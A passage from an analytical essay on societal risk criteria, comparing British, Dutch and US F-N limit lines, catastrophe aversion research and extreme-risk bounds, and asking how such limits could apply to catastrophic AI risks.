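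HSE never set an exact cut-off between those prices. In its guidance, it assumed that the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit should be at least 1 and should rise as the risk approaches the upper line, and it mentioned 10 as a suggested maximum. ALARP is more flexible than a limit line, since under ALARP a company can't stop improving just because its curve has dipped below the line. However, the outcome also depends heavily on the company's own cost estimates.

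For societal risk, the guidance called the top region "uncomfortably high" rather than "intolerable", and stated that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. Under the guidance, operators should make affordable improvements voluntarily and wait for old equipment to be replaced. Yet a technical group advising HSE had concluded in 2009 that an operator that ignored societal risk might fail to show that it had met its legal duties, according to Stanley and colleagues.

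After 1999, operators of the most hazardous sites had to report how likely major accidents were and how many people they could affect. HSE used these reports to estimate the risk around all of the roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites. HSE specialist O'Donnell (2009) reports in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment for land use* that about 50 exceeded the criterion. O'Donnell describes the test as an accident that could "harm" 50 or more people, which may be broader than the 50 deaths in the criterion. Even so, HSE evidently used the limit to decide which 4% of sites to examine first, rather than as a ceiling.

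The government tried to go further, and in a 2007 consultation most respondents wanted societal risk to count in decisions about plants and the land around them. O'Donnell expected new rules in 2010 or 2011. In 2018, Stanley and colleagues reported that ministers had still not decided how to apply the idea, and that the chemical industry feared losing business abroad if the criteria were too strict.

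Companies apply the criteria themselves and often get them wrong. One common mistake is to confuse individual risk with societal risk. If the limit on individual risk is 1 in 100,000, some assessors conclude that the limit for ten people is 1 in a million, but the limit on individual risk is the same however many people the hazard threatens. Another mistake is to apply the limit for a whole site to each accident scenario. If a site has 20 scenarios, each just within the limit for 50 deaths, its total risk is about 20 times the limit. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by testing the risks of cyberattack, pathogen release and loss of control separately against a limit meant for their total.

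HSE also warned that it had designed the criterion for large industrial sites, and that the same figure might be wrong for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Both of those are arguably closer to a chemical explosion than an AI-assisted pathogen release is, since each happens at a known place to people whom an analyst can count. The pathogen from the first section, with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing 5,000 deaths, would be 500 times over the British line and 25 million times over the Dutch line. However, neither government has ever agreed to judge such a risk by its line.

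### The gap between the lines

The United States has a third line, for plants that store or process liquefied natural gas. Under the National Fire Protection Association's standard NFPA 59A, risks above 10⁻³/N are unacceptable, risks below 10⁻⁵/N are acceptable, and those in between fall in an ALARP region. The table gives the highest tolerable yearly frequency under each country's upper line.

| Deaths, N or more | Britain, extended with slope 1 | US, NFPA 59A | Netherlands, fixed sites |
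|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 50 | 2×10⁻⁴ | 2×10⁻⁵ | 4×10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |

The British limit is 100 times the Dutch one at ten deaths, 500 times at 50 and 10,000 times at 1,000. A plant exactly on the British line would kill an average of about 0.056 people a year in accidents with 10 to 1,000 deaths. One exactly on the Dutch line would kill about 0.0002, nearly 300 times fewer.

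In practice the two countries are closer than that. The Dutch line marks the point where officials must give fuller reasons, and the upper British line marks the top of a region where companies must keep making improvements. At ten deaths, the Dutch line coincides with the lower British line, which marked broadly acceptable risks. So for accidents of that size, the Dutch require fuller reasons above the same level below which the British would have largely stopped requiring justification. For larger accidents, the steeper Dutch line is stricter than even the lower British one, by a factor of 100 at 1,000 deaths.

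American regulators faced the question of where to set a limit line when companies wanted to move liquefied natural gas by rail. The Federal Railroad Administration commissioned Ehrhart, Brooks and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories to review existing criteria around the world. Their report, *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), recommended the NFPA 59A lines, which it placed in the middle of the range found across countries and industries.

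They rejected the Dutch practice of judging transport by the kilometre because it can make a long route look safer than a short one with the same expected deaths. Suppose every kilometre of a 100-kilometre railway is exactly on the Dutch transport line. Across the whole route, accidents killing 1,000 or more would then have a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year, exactly the American limit. Accidents killing ten or more would have a frequency of 10⁻² a year, a hundred times the American limit. Which rule is stricter therefore depends on the route's length and the accident's size as well as the number in the formula.

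The review also covers limits on individual risk, which vary by regulator too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for people living near a reactor is 5 in 10 million a year, set at 0.1% of the average American's yearly risk of dying in an accident. The Dutch limit is 1 in a million, while HSE treats risks to the public as intolerable only above 1 in 10,000. The highest of these figures is 200 times the lowest, a much smaller gap than the one between the British and Dutch lines at 1,000 deaths.

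Differences in chemistry or engineering can't explain gaps of this size, because Dutch and British plants handle much the same substances. The Federal Railroad Administration review states that no mathematical model can determine whether a calculated risk is acceptable. Regulators can consider the accident record of an older technology, everyday risks, a comparable case that people have already accepted, costs and benefits, or expert opinion. Each method requires someone to choose the comparison. Britain's HSE chose a comparable case, Canvey Island, and the nuclear commission chose everyday risks. If HSE had started from a safer site than Canvey, its limit would probably be lower today.

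An AI regulator would have trouble basing a limit line on a comparable case, because no parliament has examined an estimated yearly frequency of mass deaths from an AI system and judged it tolerable. California's threshold of more than 50 people happens to be close to HSE's figure, but it lacks the frequency needed for a base point, and it has no slope. A regulator that wanted a limit line would have to supply both and say openly how often it was willing to let such an event happen.

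## Deciding whether one large disaster is worse than many small ones

A limit line with a slope of 2, like the Dutch one, gives extra weight to accidents with many deaths. People disagree about whether 1,000 deaths in a single event should count for more than 1,000 deaths in separate events.

Comparing the risk of one large disaster with the risk of many small ones is fair only if both have the same expected deaths. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call one risk more catastrophic than another if the expected deaths are equal but the possible death tolls are more spread out. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less spread-out risk, and catastrophe acceptance is the opposite. Someone who is neutral cares only about the expected deaths.

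The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a family of four who must fly when one of the four available planes, nobody knows which, has a fatal defect. If they fly together, there is a one-in-four chance that all four die and a three-in-four chance that nobody does. If they take separate planes, exactly one of them will die. Under both plans, the expected number of deaths is one and each person's risk is one in four. Schelling thought the family should fly together, because that almost removes the prospect of bereavement. An adviser who gave extra weight to avoiding large disasters would have to recommend separate planes. The US president and vice president travel separately because losing both at once would do damage that losing one would not.

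### Extra damage, dread and moral weight

The most concrete reason to treat one large disaster as worse than many small ones is that it causes extra damage. If 1,000 people die in one small town, the town may also lose its doctors, its main employer and most of the relatives who would have looked after the orphans. Scattered deaths rarely cause such losses. Analysts can roughly estimate this damage and add it to the deaths. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proposed something similar in *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* (1980), with one model for the direct personal impact of deaths and another for their indirect impact on society.

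Public dread is another reason to treat one large disaster as worse than many small ones. People fear rare disasters more than their average death toll would suggest, and a government may want to respect that fear. Dread can also cause more deaths. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some Americans drove instead of flying. According to *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, which uses federal traffic data for the following three months, more people died because of the extra driving than died as passengers on the four hijacked planes. An assessor can count those road deaths as additional damage from the attacks. It is harder to defend giving a risk more weight merely because voters fear it, since the fear may be mistaken.

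Some people also hold the moral view that concentrated loss is worse in itself, so a death weighs more when other people die at the same time. No data can confirm or refute that judgement. People who hold it might cite the destruction of a whole village, with its dialect and customs, but the loss of a dialect is extra damage, even if nobody can price it, and not a reason to give each death more weight.

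In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argued that there is too little justification for modeling an accident's societal impact with any function of N, the number of deaths. That includes N^α with α above 1, the simple formula that the reasons above might seem to support. Their main objection was that an accident is also a signal of future trouble. Three Mile Island killed nobody, so N^α gives it a score of zero, yet it badly shook public confidence in nuclear power. A bus crash that kills 30 people may change very little, because people already know how buses crash. If they are right, an assessor has to consider what each kind of accident would reveal about the technology, which can't be read from the death toll.

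### The conflict between equal risk and avoiding catastrophe

Catastrophe aversion also conflicts with a preference for sharing risk equally. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) proved that anyone who has this preference and judges outcomes by the number of deaths must be willing to gamble on larger death tolls.

For example, suppose a job carries a total 20% risk of death, and a manager can either assign all of it to one worker or give two workers an independent 10% risk each. Expected deaths are 0.2 in both cases.

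| | One worker bears all the risk | Each worker bears half |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that nobody dies | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Probability of one death | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Probability of two deaths | 0 | 0.01 |

Splitting one worker's 20% risk of death into independent 10% risks for two workers replaces a 2% chance of one death with a 1% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of two. A manager who considers this an improvement is catastrophe accepting by definition. A manager who scored each outcome by the square of the number of deaths would prefer to put the whole risk on one person, because the expected score is 0.20 for that arrangement and 0.18 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.22 when the risk is shared. The same happens with other numbers because the probability that both workers die is p₁ × p₂, which for a fixed sum of p₁ and p₂ is largest when they are equal.

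The proof assumes that the workers' risks are independent, but in real catastrophes they usually aren't. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich's *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2018) extends the result to correlated risks and shows when more equality still makes a situation more catastrophic. In many practical decisions, reducing the chance of a catastrophe doesn't require making risks less equal. If both workers sit beside the same boiler, one explosion kills both, and the probability of two deaths is 0.10. Moving one of them next to a second, independent boiler with the same risk lowers that probability to 0.01, while each worker's risk stays at 10%. An AI-assisted pathogen release is more like the shared boiler, because it would expose many people at once. Measures that stop it from spreading between cities could reduce the largest death tolls without making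 risks less equal.

Fairness can also mean equal outcomes, not only equal chances. Schelling's family flies together so that nobody is left to mourn. Rheinberger and Treich suspect that this wish for equal outcomes may be the main reason many people accept catastrophic risks. Taken to its limit, the wish is absurd, because outcomes are most equal when everyone survives or everyone dies.

### How people answer when asked

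Regulators have often assumed that the public is catastrophe averse. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that people seemed more willing to accept the toll of many small accidents than that of rare severe ones. Nuclear engineers had inferred this from behaviour, since society tolerates everyday hazards and worries about reactors. But people may worry about reactors for reasons unrelated to the number of deaths per accident, so it is better to ask them directly whether they consider one large accident worse than many small ones.

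Rheinberger and Treich collected 19 results from studies of attitudes to catastrophe. They classed 13 as showing catastrophe acceptance, three as aversion and three as mixed.

Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% agreed, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When the same people had to decide how to spend a safety budget, 23% preferred to prevent large accidents. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff surveyed several hundred students and found that more than 70% would rather reduce accidents that kill one person than accidents that kill 300.

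Rheinberger (2010) asked participants to choose between combinations of road accident frequency and death toll. Their choices fitted a social cost of N^0.84 for an accident that kills N people. On that scale, one accident that kills six people is as bad as about 4.5 accidents that kill one person each. Some participants explained that they would hold a planner responsible for a string of small accidents but would regard a rare large one as chance.

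Aversion to large accidents seems more common among officials and for dreaded technologies, though this pattern comes from only a handful of studies. Hubert and colleagues (1991) asked 22 senior French administrators what probability of an accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths would be as bad as a one-in-ten chance of an accident with ten. A neutral person would answer one in 100 and one in 1,000, but the administrators' answers showed strong aversion. They were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about blame. Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found aversion in choices about nuclear power. People concentrated on how many an accident would kill and largely ignored its probability. In Sweden, Carlsson and colleagues (2012) found that the public preferred to prevent frequent single deaths on the roads, while public administrators split, with roughly 40% on each side and 20% indifferent.

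The third study that found aversion, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982), asked whether society should sacrifice one unidentified person out of 100 or let all 100 run independent one-in-100 risks of death. Of 118 people, 100 approved of the sacrifice. But when Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of their 53 subjects preferred the gamble. Neither result is much evidence about how people judge disasters, because the gamble has only about a 0.3% chance of killing five or more people.

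Wording matters at least as much. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem (1981), a disease threatens 600 people, and one programme has a certain result while the other is a gamble with the same expected deaths. When the programmes were described as 400 people dying or a two-thirds chance of 600 dying, 78% of people took the gamble. Describing the same programmes by the number of people saved led 72% to choose the certain one. When Druckman (2001) gave both descriptions together, 43% chose the certain programme.

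The count of 13 results out of 19 probably overstates how much people accept catastrophes. For example, Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. All but one preferred to give everyone a 10% risk of death instead of giving half the islanders 5% and the other half 15%. The review classes this as catastrophe acceptance because the number of deaths varies more under the equal division. But the standard deviation is 3.0 deaths under the equal division and 2.96 under the unequal one, a difference no subject is likely to have noticed, so they were choosing the equal division because it was fair. Other studies in the count found that people become less sensitive to each additional death as the numbers grow. They may be failing to imagine the larger death tolls, and many of them would probably not defend this reaction.

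Britain's Health and Safety Executive funded a separate set of studies on dread, which Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2007) reported in *Valuation of health and safety benefits*. In focus groups, 78 people decided which of two risks of death they would rather see increase, first without knowing the causes and then knowing them. The change in their answers measured dread. They clearly dreaded murder, train accidents, fires in public places and drowning. But they also cared about how large each risk already was, and train accidents and public fires kill so few people that the small size of these risks largely offset the dread. The researchers recommended valuing each prevented death at £1.38 million in every context they studied.

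In the second HSE-funded study, 313 people judged which of two groups of deaths was worse. With everything else equal, 92% thought 50 deaths worse than 25. The numbers mattered much less when people knew the causes. About 72% thought ten deaths from asbestos were worse than 15 from smoking, and about 75% thought 25 deaths from asbestos were worse than 50 from smoking, mostly because they held smokers responsible for their own deaths. These experiments varied the cause and number of deaths but not whether the deaths happened together, so they are evidence about dread and blame. They still suggest that people who seem averse to large accidents may really dislike accidents that are someone else's fault.

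When asked directly, most people do not show catastrophe aversion, at least for accidents with up to a few hundred deaths. Few of the studies covered accidents with more than 1,000 deaths, and the studies generally considered only deaths, so they cannot show how people would weigh the collapse of a hospital system or a government. A regulator may still have good reasons for a slope of 2, but public demand is a weak one. Dutch policy has been inconsistent about giving large death tolls extra weight. Jongejan (2008) found in *How safe is safe enough?* that limit lines for industrial accidents did so, while cost-benefit analyses for flood defences counted every death equally.

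### Why limit lines give inconsistent verdicts

Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that limit lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable decisions, whatever one thinks about large accidents. This problem is more basic than the choice of slope, and choosing the right slope would not remove it.

An example shows how a decision based on the line F(N) = 10⁻²/N, the British limit extended with a slope of 1, can be unreasonable. System X has only one type of accident, which kills 50 people and happens 3×10⁻⁴ times a year, so it is above the line. System Y can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its F-N curve is just below the line at every size.

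| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio of F(N) to the limit | 1.5 | just under 1 |
| Verdict | fails | passes |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.015 | about 0.075 |
| Expected sum of deaths squared a year | 0.75 | about 20 |

X fails the line's test and Y passes, although Y kills five times as many people on average. A catastrophe-averse person who scores each accident by the square of its deaths should object to this result even more, because Y is about 27 times worse than X on that measure.

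This happens because the test depends only on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line. Evans and Verlander point out that it is equivalent to a minimax rule, in which the regulator chooses the option whose worst point is least bad and ignores everything else. Rotterdam's exceedance factor works this way too. In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj gives another example using the same line. A system that has only one type of accident and lies exactly on the line has 0.01 expected deaths a year, whether the accident kills one person or 1,000. By this test it is about as acceptable as System Y, which has 7.5 times as many expected deaths.

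The inconsistency appears when an assessor combines systems. Evans, who compiled the British rail figures, restated the argument with Høj in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (2023). They use the very lax limit 1/N to keep the numbers round. One plant has a ten-death accident 0.1 times a year and another has a 100-death accident 0.01 times a year, so each is exactly at its limit. If a regulator assesses the plants together and adds their limits, the total is 2/N. The combined frequency is then 0.11 against a limit of 0.2 at ten deaths, and 0.01 against 0.02 at 100 deaths. The pair therefore reaches at most 55% of the limit, though neither plant has changed.

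Now suppose that each plant has accidents 1.5 times as often as its limit allows. Together they reach 82.5% of the combined limit and pass. A regulator could instead apply a single 1/N line to the pair, but then the two original plants, which passed separately, would together exceed the line at ten deaths. In both cases the result depends on where someone drew the boundary of the system. This boundary is particularly easy to move for AI, because a company can present two models as one product or one model as several.

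### Adding up expected disutility

Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility instead. Disutility is a score for how bad an accident is, and expected disutility is the average score a year. If accident type i happens fᵢ times a year and kills nᵢ people, the formula is

D = Σ fᵢ × u(nᵢ).

With u(n) = n, D is the expected number of deaths. Someone who is catastrophe averse can choose u(n) = n^α with α above 1, and the last row of the table above shows D for α = 2. The method uses the whole F-N curve and treats combined systems consistently, because the scores of separate systems add. If two plants are each within their allowance, together they are within the combined allowance, and if each exceeds its allowance, together they exceed the combined one.

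Another advantage of D is that it lets us express catastrophe aversion in money. For a system with one type of accident, a limit line with slope α works like a disutility of n^α, because F × n^α is the same at every point on the line. Høj converted this disutility into money, using 7 million Swiss francs as the value of a statistical life. With a slope of 1, every death counts as 7 million francs. With a slope of 2, each death counts as 700 million in an accident that kills 100 people and 7 billion in one that kills 1,000. The larger accident is then as bad as losing 7 trillion francs. With a slope of 3, it is as bad as losing 7,000 trillion, at least 70 times the world's yearly output. Høj concludes that assessors should estimate the indirect consequences of large accidents directly instead of using the slope to represent them.

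With a high α, expected disutility depends most on the inputs that analysts know least about. Half of System Y's score of 20 comes from the accident that kills 1,000 people once in 100,000 years, and the estimated frequency of that accident is probably the least reliable number in the analysis. Rheinberger and Treich report that Bedford (2013) objects to treating the estimated frequency of a very rare event as its known probability, and proposes a disutility function that allows for the uncertainty.

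Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, worried that maximising expected utility limits what a society may sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe, and that the limit shrinks in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. Roughly, if the worst outcome is to lose everything and its probability is one in 1,000, then removing the risk is worth at most a thousandth of everything. Some people will find that sensible, while others will think it shows that averages are the wrong guide to disasters from which a society could not recover.

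Defenders of limit lines can also reply that a line is meant as a screening tool, not as a utility function. Rheinberger and Treich describe how regulators who use one often discard the options above the line first and then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. Britain's HSE used its criterion to screen sites, and the ALARP duty would still apply to System Y after it passed the screening.

This defence works if the line only determines which sites inspectors visit first, but not if passing the test ends the inquiry, because then nobody looks at Y. Rheinberger and Treich criticise even the two-step approach because it lacks a firm theoretical basis for deciding what to discard. Printing the expected deaths next to every F-N curve would be an easy improvement, and it would have revealed the problem with Y immediately.

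### What to write down before using a slope of 2 for AI

A slope of 2 can reverse the ranking of two risks. An AI system that causes 500 separate deaths a year kills 100 times as many people on average as the pathogen release from the first section, which has 5,000 deaths and a frequency of one in 1,000 a year. But squaring the deaths in each event before multiplying by its frequency gives the AI system a score of 500 and the pathogen release a score of 25,000. An assessor who wants that result should write down the following before drawing the criterion line.

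1. The reason for the extra weight. If it is extra damage, such as patients who die because hospitals are full, the assessor should estimate that damage separately and use a slope of 1. Doing both would count it twice.
2. The price this implies at the death tolls in the scenarios. On Høj's figures, a slope of 2 values the pathogen release at 175 trillion francs, or 35 billion for each death. If nobody in the organisation would defend that number, the slope is too steep.
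3. The people whose judgement the slope represents. The surveys don't support attributing it to the public, so a legislature, regulator or company board has to adopt it under its own name.
4. The system that the line covers, and what happens to the limit when two systems merge or one splits.
5. The largest death toll in the analysis and the evidence for it. If the release could kill 50,000 people instead of 5,000 at the same frequency, expected deaths would rise tenfold and the squared score a hundredfold. The assessor should report both totals, with and without the largest event.
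6. Who would bear the risk after any safety measure. Moving all the dangerous research to one remote laboratory might greatly improve the squared score by leaving a few hundred staff and neighbours with most of the danger. They should hear about that before the decision, and the score alone will not tell them.

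## Extending limit lines to millions of deaths

The formula for a limit line, F(N) = C/N^α, gives a maximum frequency for any death toll, including tolls far larger than those regulators had in mind. The British line, extended with a slope of 1, limits events that kill a million or more people to 10⁻⁸ a year, or once in 100 million years. The Dutch line limits them to 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or once in a million billion years, which is about 70,000 times the age of the universe. For an event that kills all eight billion people on Earth, the limit is about 10⁻¹² a year on the British line and 10⁻²³ on the Dutch line.

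An AI regulator shouldn't adopt these figures as they stand, because both lines are limits for a single industrial site. If a country has 1,000 sites and each is on its line, the national frequency of disasters is 1,000 times the limit for one site. A chemical plant threatens only the people who live or work nearby, whereas AI risk might come from a handful of sources, any one of which could endanger everybody. Someone therefore has to decide how many sources share the tolerated risk and how many people they expose to it.

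### A national allowance for deaths

A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences dealt with this problem by starting from the whole country and working down to the single site. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, another chapter of the engineering textbook, gives the committee's rule as

E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β.

E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year from an activity nationwide, and σ(N) is the standard deviation of the yearly toll. The factor k, for which the committee proposed a value of 3, sets the penalty for variation in the toll. The policy factor β is higher for activities that people choose and benefit from: 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving, 0.1 for flooding and 0.01 for a nearby factory. The committee derived its approach from accident statistics, assuming that existing death rates reflect what society has come to accept. That is doubtful, since people may live with a risk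 because they don't know about it or can't change it.

The standard deviation makes the rule stricter about large accidents. Suppose one activity has a 1 in 100 chance a year of killing one person, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of killing 100. Both have 0.01 expected deaths a year. The variance for an accident that has probability p and always kills N people is p(1 − p)N², so the standard deviations are about 0.0995 and 1.00. (The textbook leaves out the square on N and prints 0.0099 and 0.995.) With k = 3, the activities score 0.31 and 3.01, so the large accident counts as about ten times worse.

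The rule also produces a limit line with a slope of 2. Suppose that an activity takes place at n independent sites, each with a yearly probability p of an accident that kills N people. The variances add up, so the national standard deviation is about N√(np). For rare, large accidents, expected deaths are tiny beside kσ, and an analyst can ignore them. The rule then becomes kN√(np) ≤ 100β, or

p ≤ C/N², where C = (100β / (k√n))².

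With β = 0.03, k = 3 and 1,000 sites, C is 10⁻³, which exactly matches the Dutch line for chemical plants. This match is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks, because it depends on setting β to 0.03. The textbook's value for a factory, 0.01, would give a line nine times stricter.

With only one source in the country, C rises to 1. For a source that endangers the whole world, an assessor could increase the allowance in proportion to population. The world has about 460 times as many people as the Netherlands, so C becomes 460², or about 2×10⁵. The limit for a million deaths is then 2×10⁻⁷ a year, or once in 5 million years. Scaling the deaths down to the Dutch population gives the same result. A global disaster that killed a million people, spread evenly, would kill about 2,200 in the Netherlands, and the Dutch rule for a single source allows 2,200 deaths at a frequency of 1/2,200², or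 about 2×10⁻⁷ a year.

| Assumptions | C | Limit for a million deaths | Limit for eight billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 Dutch sites, β = 0.03 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2×10⁻²³ |
| One source, Dutch population, β = 0.03 | 1 | 10⁻¹² | 2×10⁻²⁰ |
| One source, world population, β = 0.03 | 2×10⁵ | 2×10⁻⁷ | 3×10⁻¹⁵ |
| One source, world population, β = 0.01 | 2×10⁴ | 2×10⁻⁸ | 4×10⁻¹⁶ |
| One source, world population, β = 0.1 | 2×10⁶ | 2×10⁻⁶ | 4×10⁻¹⁴ |

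No government has adopted the worldwide versions, which only illustrate how much the limit depends on the assumptions behind it. Changing the number of sources and the population raises the limit by a factor of about 200 million. The choice of β can then change it by another factor of 100, depending on whether AI is judged to be more like a factory that brings its neighbours no benefit or more like living in a prosperous delta.

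The number of sources is also hard to determine. If ten developers posed independent risks, each would get a tenth of C. But developers use similar training methods and sell to many of the same customers, so one flaw might affect several models at once. If all ten always failed together, each would get a hundredth of C under the rule.

The British limit becomes surprisingly lenient when scaled up in a similar way. Britain had roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites. If every site were exactly on the line, the national frequency would be 14/N a year. The world has about 120 times Britain's population, so the worldwide limit would be about 1,700/N a year, which would allow an event killing a million people once in 600 years. The Health and Safety Executive never approved such a limit, and most sites were below the line. Still, the British and Dutch lines can give a limit for a million deaths anywhere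 between once in 600 years and once in a million billion years, depending on how an assessor extends them.

Limits on individual risk are easier to extend, because they stay the same however many people are exposed. The Dutch limit is an extra risk of death of one in a million a year. TU Delft calculates that a constant risk at this level shortens an average life by about a day. The limit also caps the risk of extinction, but at a very high level. An event that killed everyone could have a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year without breaking the limit, although that would mean 8,000 expected deaths a year.

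### Standards for Dutch floods

The Netherlands has set standards for disasters that could kill thousands of people, because failed flood defences could put whole districts under water. The country has about 100 "dike rings", areas protected by flood defences and high ground. In 2014 the government proposed that nobody's yearly risk of dying in a flood should exceed 1 in 100,000. To meet that limit, the defences around a ring may fail at most once in 10,000 years, on the cautious assumption that a flood would kill a tenth of the people exposed.

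The national rule adds a limit on large death tolls. With β = 0.1 and 100 dike rings, C is 0.11, so a flood that kills 1,000 people may happen at most about once in 9 million years. This limit is stricter than the one for individual risk whenever a flood would kill more than about 33 people. A third criterion compares the cost of stronger dikes with the damage they prevent. In TU Delft's worked example, the strictest of the three determines how safe the defences must be.

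At any given death toll, the flood line is about 110 times more lenient than the line for chemical plants. A factor of ten comes from the smaller number of sites and a factor of 11 from the higher β. TU Delft's reason for the higher β is that people get some benefit from living behind a dike but none from living beside someone else's factory.

Since 2017 the Dutch standards have specified a tolerable probability of failure for the flood defences themselves. Policymakers consider the possible deaths when they set this probability, and engineers then use a dike's height, its soil and storm records to calculate whether it meets the standard. An AI regulator could similarly set a tolerable frequency of mass deaths and derive from it a requirement for a particular safeguard, such as the largest share of dangerous requests that may get past it. The link between the safeguard and deaths would be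 far less certain than for a dike, because attackers adapt to safeguards.

### Frequencies too low to demonstrate

A limit is hard to enforce if nobody can show that a system meets it. If no disaster happens in T years, an analyst can be 95% confident that its annual frequency is below about 3/T. Showing from experience that the frequency is below 10⁻⁸ would therefore take 300 million years without a disaster, and even the worldwide limit of 2×10⁻⁷ would take 15 million. Running a million copies of an AI model for a year would count as a million years of experience only if the copies failed independently, but these disasters may need many copies to act together or one attacker to succeed once.

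Sometimes a version of the experiment has already happened in nature. In 1999 some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory could create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter and eventually consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but for further reassurance they looked at cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions. Busza and colleagues reasoned from the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years, and Dar and colleagues from the observed rate of supernovae. Dar's group concluded that the chance of a catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2×10⁻⁸, which it called a "safe and stringent upper bound".

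Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that bound by the world's population, then about six billion, and got 120 expected deaths. The most cautious assumptions of Busza's group gave a bound of 10⁻⁵, or 60,000 expected deaths. A bound is the highest risk consistent with the evidence, and Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero. To judge whether the bound was reassuring without the theoretical arguments, Kent supposed that the risk equalled the bound and asked whether officials would still go ahead with the collider. They would surely not have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Anyone who weighs every death equally should object just as much to a 2×10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion, and anyone who is catastrophe averse should object more.

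The physicists made worse mistakes than failing to multiply. Dar's group wrote that its bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years, which is 50 million ten-year runs. If the risk in each run equalled the bound, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be 63%. Busza's group at first described bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", then withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. According to Kent, the US government had authorised the collider partly because of the original version.

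Kent also tried to work out an acceptable level of risk. Britain's radiation authority wanted the yearly risk from a nuclear waste site kept below one in a million, and Kent estimated that an accident there would typically kill about five people. Allowing the same number of expected deaths per year from a catastrophe that kills all six billion people gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting lost future generations would lower the limit to 10⁻²². On an F-N plot, the 10⁻¹⁵ limit corresponds to a line with a slope of 1 and a base point 2,000 times stricter than the British one.

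This part of Kent's argument is weaker than the test of 120 deaths. The radiation authority set its figures to protect each member of the most exposed group, so they are closer to a limit on individual risk, which would be the same for five people as for six billion. The waste-site figure has the same defect as the chemical lines because it applies to one site among several.

Others objected that such strict limits would stop most research, or that they ignored its benefits. Kent conceded that benefits could justify a risk but said they could not make it negligible. Some physicists preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below the natural risk from asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that everyone dies eventually. Alvaro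 de Rujula, who led a panel at the European laboratory CERN, thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

Any very small calculated risk has another problem, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The argument behind the number may be wrong. The probability of disaster is then

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound argument) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed).

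Suppose a safety argument gives a risk of 10⁻¹⁵, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be one in a million. The total risk is then about 10⁻⁹, a million times the stated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. A more precise calculation would not help, but an independent argument for the same conclusion might. Careful people made such mistakes in the collider debate. Kent's own article misstated one of the bounds by a factor of two until it was corrected in 2015, though the error did not affect its conclusions.

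Safety arguments for AI are newer than those for colliders, and they have no evidence comparable to the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions. It would be generous to assume that only one in 1,000 AI safety arguments contains a serious mistake. For the foreseeable future, a claim that an AI system's yearly risk of causing a million deaths is below 10⁻⁸ will depend on how much people trust the argument behind it.

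### Limits that people have proposed for AI

Few people have named an acceptable chance of killing everyone. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, would have stopped the first tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was greater than three in a million. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes this as the only documented attempt to set a limit on that risk. Compton estimated that the actual chance was slightly lower, but his estimate was probably worthless, since Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, said that ignition was impossible. The physicist Max Tegmark has applied the idea to AI. In a press report archived as News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, he asks companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the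 probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system. Someone would still have to choose an acceptable limit for that probability.

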